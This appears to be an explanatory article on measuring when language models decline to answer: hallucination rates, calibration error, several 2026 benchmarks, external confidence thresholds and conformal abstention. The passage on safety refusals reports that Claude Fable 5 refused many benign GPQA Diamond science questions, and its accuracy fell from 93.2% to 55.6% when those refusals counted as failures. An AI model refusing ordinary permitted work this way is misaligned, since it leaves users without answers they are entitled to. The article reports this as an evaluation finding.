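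A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it makes no more errors, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though its accuracy has improved.

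Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a real case in which both rates rose. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, these rates mean:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 126 | 434 |
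| Claude Fable 5.1 | 672 | 238 | 90 | 434 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave full answers to 36 more questions than Claude Fable 5, with 18 more right and 18 more wrong. The two models' net scores are therefore the same if each error loses one point. If each error loses three points, Claude Fable 5 would score −6 and Claude Fable 5.1 would score −42, so both would do slightly better by declining every question.

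The next table compares several 2026 models. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published accuracy, net score or hallucination rate and are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
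|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appears on both leaderboards. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gave confidence scores near 100% so often that its calibration error was close to that of a model that always gives 100%. On AA-Omniscience, it left nearly a quarter of the questions without a full answer, and it had the highest net score until Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The questions differ, and the model may be more overconfident on the expert problems of Humanity's Last Exam than on factual recall. Even so, its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam would have poorly predicted how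 often it declines on AA-Omniscience.

Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had almost the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 56% in Artificial Analysis' March 2026 results. But its hallucination rate was 88%, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported at launch. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a rate of 88%, although it was the most consistent of the ten models in RiskEval.

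A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining too often. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 1%. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is no higher than 46. Together, these figures imply that it got at most about 48% of the questions right and gave no full answer to about half. That may be sensible where mistakes are serious, but the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

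### Similar knowledge, different habits

Models with similar knowledge can decline at very different rates, as OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered almost every question and got fewer than a quarter right, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, so the two models differ little in what they know.

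GPT-5-mini is slightly less accurate than o4-mini, but if each error subtracts one point, it scores about −5 per 100 questions (16.0 right minus 20.8 wrong), while o4-mini scores below −50. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is about 25%, and o4-mini's is close to 100%.

Calibration results would have given little warning of this. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that both models had significantly lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. A reader could have taken that as a sign that o4-mini would decline when it didn't know the answer. A stricter test would measure o4-mini's calibration on the SimpleQA questions themselves, since it could be worse there.

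### When every answer is wrong

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, tested models on questions they had no good grounds to answer. They built the test, MedQAbstain, from existing multiple-choice medical exams by removing the correct option from each question and adding "I abstain", which the prompt described as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. They also varied the difficulty of the wrong options and whether the questions included images, and asked the models for their confidence.

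The models rarely abstained in any of these settings, even when Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options. Hiding the question is the most telling test because a model that is shown the question might pick the least bad option, but without the question it has no reason to prefer any of them. An explicit option to abstain doesn't have the same effect everywhere, since naming "I abstain" as an option made the small open models Moon tested decline most trivia questions. A model may treat a multiple-choice exam as if one of the medical options must be right.

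MedQAbstain can't show how well a model chooses which questions to decline, because a model should decline all of them and would pass by abstaining on every medical question. Calibration is also less informative here than usual. Since no medical option is correct, accuracy on the answered questions is 0 and ECE is just the average stated confidence. If two models gave a patient the same wrong answers, one with 20% confidence and the other with 90%, their ECEs would be 0.2 and 0.9.

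### Restraint and calibration in fourteen models

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, report both calibration and declining. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups. One group covers invented people, places and works, another covers events after the model's training data ends, and a third covers very obscure facts. In the fourth, the model reads a document and must supply a value the researchers have blanked out.

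The test covered 14 models in August 2026, without tools or extended reasoning. A fixed set of rules sorted each reply into an abstention, a hedge, a plain correct answer or a plain wrong one. A second prompt then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Restraint is the share of replies that are abstentions or hedges, and expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated only on the plain answers. This table shows seven of the models.

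| Model | Declined or hedged | Plain wrong answers | ECE of plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best calibration of all 14 models but the second-lowest restraint. Its ECE was about half that of GPT-4o mini, yet the two models declined or hedged equally often and gave nearly the same number of plain wrong answers. Only about 12% of GPT-5.4-mini's plain answers were right. Since its ECE was 0.37, the average confidence it reported in those answers when asked can't have been above 49%, even though it had given them without qualification.

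Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between restraint and good calibration is 0.17, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to +0.6. Şenol and colleagues say that the two do not reliably vary together, but they do not claim that they are independent. The correlation is positive only because of Anthropic's four Claude models, which had the highest restraint and mostly good calibration. Among the other ten models, it is −0.31.

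A model's rank also depends on the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best overall score of the 14 models on invented names but came eleventh on the blanked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented names and first on the documents. A company that wants a model to answer from its own files could choose badly if it relied on a ranking based on trivia.

The design limits what the results show in several ways. Restraint counts as good on every question, even though the models gave plain correct answers to 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts. The score leaves out ordinary questions that a model should answer, so it can't detect a model that declines too much in normal use. No answer can be right on the invented names and blanked-out documents, so ECE has the same problem there as in MedQAbstain. Each model's ECE also covers a different set of answers, because the models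 declined different questions.

Şenol and colleagues combine these measures into one score, in which restraint counts for 30%, avoiding plain wrong answers for 45% and calibration for 25%. The first two overlap almost completely here, since they differ only by the plain correct answers. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgment about which failures matter most. They also compared the automatic labels with human ones on 560 replies and found that the automatic ones exaggerated the differences between models. Because the study banned extended reasoning, its results may not apply to models that people normally use with reasoning switched on.

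Models scored their abstentions inconsistently, which further supports the decision to leave abstentions out of ECE. Under the confidence prompt, models were supposed to report 0 if they had given no factual answer, but the share of abstentions that received exactly 0 ranged from 7% to 80% across models. Some models instead gave figures such as 0.95, probably rating their confidence in the decision to decline. Including abstentions would therefore have changed the calibration ranking because of how models interpreted the instruction.

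### What a model comparison has to report

Comparing models requires at least the share of questions that each one answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, measured on the same questions. From these shares, a reader can calculate a score for any penalty for wrong answers. The table shows such scores, in points per 100 questions, for the two models that have figures from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

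| Penalty for an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 17 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice when the penalty for mistakes is zero, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better at each of the other penalties. A reader could not tell from a calibration error or a hallucination rate where the order changes. The table is based on the assumption that each model would give the same replies whatever the penalty. Testing that assumption requires running the models under at least two stated penalties.

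These counts don't show whether a model declined the right questions. To find out, an evaluator has to run the model again with abstention forbidden and check its answers to the questions it declined. If GPT-5-mini had answered most of those correctly on SimpleQA, it would have been declining too often. A test also needs a mix of questions the model can and can't answer, because a model can score well on a set like MedQAbstain by declining everything.

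Safety refusals should be reported separately. Anthropic offers an option that sends a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when Claude Fable 5 refuses it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.2% accuracy on GPQA Diamond with this option, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, accuracy fell to 55.6% and the rank to 94th. The older model must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Artificial Analysis also used the option, so its figures for Claude Fable 5 include some replies from another model.

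A comparison that includes calibration should report how confidence was obtained, whether the calibration score covers every question or only those the model answered, and the model's accuracy on the same questions. A ranking measure such as AUROC would also help, because higher accuracy alone can lower calibration error. Any correlation between calibration and declining also needs an uncertainty interval, because the sample is a few dozen models at most, many of them from the same developers.

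## Can a threshold applied outside the model decline better than the model does?

If a model declines too rarely, a developer can have it answer every question and use a separate program to withhold answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. Calibration then directly affects when the system declines, because the confidence score determines which answers it withholds. The limit of (1 + L) × ECE on the average loss from trusting a score therefore applies, provided that the ECE also holds for the questions users will ask.

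### From a confidence score to a refusal

The program first prompts the model for an answer and tells it not to abstain. It then obtains a confidence in that answer, for example by asking for a percentage or measuring P(True). Next it recalibrates this confidence by replacing it with the model's accuracy on labelled questions where its confidence was similar. Finally it shows the answer if the recalibrated confidence exceeds the threshold t, and otherwise prints "I don't know".

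Suppose the model answers 100 labelled questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

With a penalty of 3 points per error, the threshold is 75%. A program that used the stated confidence would answer the top two groups, get 47 right and 33 wrong, and score −52. With recalibrated confidence, it would answer nothing and score 0. With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50%. The program would then answer all 100 questions and score 6 using the stated confidence, or answer only the top group and score 20 using the recalibrated confidence.

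### Thresholds on stated confidence

In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues tested a version without the recalibration step. They applied the threshold for each penalty to the confidence each model had already stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below the 0 that a model earns by always abstaining. The table shows five of the models, with scores scaled for the size of the penalty as before.

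| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Overconfidence explains the negative scores. Dividing the average score by 1 + L gives

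scaled score = coverage × (accuracy of the answers shown − t),

so a score below 0 means that the answers that passed the threshold were right less often than the threshold requires. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.909. If a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right half the time, they all pass, and each loses 4.5 points on average.

GPT-5-nano came close to 0 probably because it seldom stated a confidence above 0.9, so the threshold withheld nearly all its answers. If so, its large improvement came mostly from not answering. The formula implies that the threshold still let through at least 46% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers.

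The threshold did a little better on the easier questions of GPQA Diamond, where a few models scored 0 or just above it at the same penalties. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from −0.063 to +0.007. On the school mathematics questions of GSM8K, the threshold lowered GPT-5-nano's average score over all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425. The model answered roughly 97% of these questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 0.81, so the threshold withheld many correct answers. Recalibration could have helped in both cases by lowering confidence on the hard questions and raising it on the easy ones.

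### Thresholds on recalibrated P(True)

Moon included the recalibration step, applying isotonic regression to P(True) for the 12 small open checkpoints. This method fits a curve from P(True) to accuracy, and an answer with a higher P(True) never gets a lower recalibrated confidence. Moon divided 500 trivia questions into five parts and recalibrated each part with labels from the other four.

The table compares this threshold with the models' own decisions when the prompt stated the scoring rule and allowed the reply "I abstain". Scores are points per question under the penalty that matches each threshold.

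| t | Coverage: model / external | Accuracy of answers: model / external | Score: model / external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / 0.01 |

Coverage under the external threshold can't rise with t, since any confidence above 0.9 is also above 0.5.

At t = 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better, and it was ahead at all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.9, the external threshold was ahead, but it barely beat always abstaining, and Moon calculates that regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase its lead over the models.

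The gain at 0.5 came mostly from answering more questions. To compare only the choice of questions, Moon counted how many each model had answered and picked the same number with the highest P(True). Answers were right 89% of the time on the questions with the highest P(True) and 85% of the time on the ones the models had picked, a difference well within the margin of error. The models chose questions about as well as selecting by P(True) would have, but they answered far too few for a penalty of 1 point.

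A program that kept every right answer and withheld every wrong one would score 0.47 at each threshold, and even the best result in the table is less than half of that. Recalibration can't close that gap, because it doesn't improve the ranking of the answers. Some errors are also hard to detect with any confidence score. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorized misconception consistently and confidently.

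The results change when the prompt states the scoring rule but doesn't name "I abstain". At t = 0.75, the released version of Tulu 3 scored −0.48 on its own and +0.08 with the external threshold. But OLMo 2 32B, one of the two largest models that Moon tested, scored +0.33 on its own and +0.30 with the threshold. An external threshold therefore doesn't always improve the score, even for a model that doesn't adjust to the stated penalty.

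### When the questions change

In Moon's main comparison, the labels came from the same mix of questions as the test. In practice, a developer has to calibrate on the questions available, and users may ask different ones. To test this, Moon recalibrated P(True) on one of the two trivia sets, TriviaQA, and applied the threshold to the other, PopQA, then swapped the two sets.

With labels from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored −0.26 per question, worse than always abstaining. That score and coverage imply that only about 52% of those answers were right. With labels from PopQA, the system was cautious on TriviaQA. It scored +0.06 at a threshold of 0.75, about the same as the models' own decisions, and +0.28 at 0.5, clearly better than theirs.

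The direction mattered because the same P(True) meant lower accuracy on PopQA than on TriviaQA. Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.95 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA but only 50% on PopQA. A program calibrated on TriviaQA treats them as 80% likely to be right, so it shows them to PopQA users. With a penalty of 3, each answer loses an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 point. A program calibrated on PopQA withholds them from TriviaQA users. That gives up an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per question, but withholding an answer can't push the total below 0.

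Changing the labels moved only the cut-off on P(True), because this recalibration keeps the ranking. The two sets differ in subject, difficulty and how well known their topics are, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. A developer who is unsure what users will ask would do better to calibrate on questions that are too hard than too easy.

### Conformal abstention

Some methods for choosing the cut-off, called conformal methods, use labelled examples to give a mathematical guarantee that limits how often a system will fail on new ones. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) and similar work limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. With 1,000 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, for example, the program would choose a cut-off that lets through no more than about 50 wrong answers. A system that always abstains meets any such limit, as *Pause and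 Reflect* acknowledges.

This limit can also mislead a user who receives an answer. A system that answers only 10% of questions satisfies the 5% limit even if half of its answers are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to guarantee the accuracy of the answers the system gives, in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*.

In their method, the developer chooses the coverage, 1 − α. The program computes an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each of n labelled questions, and places the cut-off so that about that share of the answers falls below it. Of the n answers, c are right, and at least a share 1 − β of right answers should pass the cut-off. The guarantee is then

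probability that an answer shown is right ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose the model gets 400 of 1,000 labelled questions right, the developer chooses 50% coverage, and 80% of the right answers pass the threshold. About 32% of all questions then get a right answer, so the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 64% on the 50% that are answered. That is enough if the penalty is 1 point per error, which requires 50%, but not if it is 3 points, which requires 75%. The guarantee doesn't take the penalty into account, so the developer has to make this comparison separately.

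The guarantee requires the labelled and future questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they could all have been drawn at random from one pool. Moon's move from TriviaQA to PopQA breaks this assumption. Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the same question sets at random into calibration and test questions, so the assumption held by design in their experiments. Their derivation also treats the accuracy on the labelled questions, c/n, as the true accuracy on future ones. With few labels, c/n is only a rough estimate.

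The cut-off's usefulness still depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on six question sets. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.70, while their own score, which comes from a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. With their score, an average of 75.0% of the answers that passed were right across the six sets. At a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answers with that accuracy would on average score the same as abstaining.

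### Training against an external threshold

A threshold can only filter the answers a model produces, whereas training can change both the answers and the decision to give them. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems, each with its own fixed penalty for errors. The copy trained with no penalty was wrong on 11.4% of the test problems and almost never abstained. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 was wrong on 2.75% and abstained on 34.4%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 10, the first copy averages about −0.25 points per problem and the second about +0.35.

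Mohamadi and colleagues then compared these specialized copies with an external threshold on the stated confidence of a model that had learned to report its confidence accurately. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty. At every other penalty level the specialized copies scored higher, with the largest lead when the penalty was high. This is good evidence that an external threshold isn't the best possible way to decide when to decline, although it comes from one small model and one kind of question. The comparison also left out a threshold on recalibrated P(True).

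Moon found the opposite on trivia questions. OLMo 3, trained on two stated thresholds, scored about 0 at t = 0.75, while an external threshold on the original model's P(True) scored +0.04. The results likely differ in part because Moon trained a single model to follow different thresholds, which is harder than training a specialized copy for each penalty. But with specialized copies, a developer needs a new one whenever the penalty changes. Training for a high penalty can also fail outright, as in an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues where a model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With an external threshold, a developer can change t without retraining the model.

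### What an external threshold costs

Labelled questions are the main requirement, though a simple recalibration may not need many. In Moon's test on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a threshold on unadjusted P(True) scored −0.89 on a metric that depends only on the decisions to answer or abstain. Recalibrating with 100 labels raised the score to −0.04, with 200 to +0.02, and with all 2,540 to only +0.04. More elaborate confidence scores need more data. Xu and colleagues used 90% of each question set to build and calibrate their system and kept 10% for testing. The labels also go out of date if users start asking different questions.

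The system has to generate every answer before it can apply the threshold. At t = 0.9, Moon's version discarded 96% of the models' answers. Measuring P(True) also adds at least one query per answer, and Moon used two, one for each order of the options "true" and "false". Stated confidence needs no extra query because the model can include it in the same reply, as in RiskEval, but developers who rely on it without recalibration risk the losses that Wang and colleagues found.

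An external threshold also makes refusals uninformative about the model itself. Moon's program withheld only answers that the model had given under an instruction never to abstain. With the scoring rule in its prompt and no program, Tulu 3 left only about 5% of trivia questions unanswered, but a user who saw the finished system decline most of them might conclude that the model is cautious. An evaluator who reports how often such a system declines therefore has to specify whether the model or the program made the decision, because another developer could use the same model without the program.
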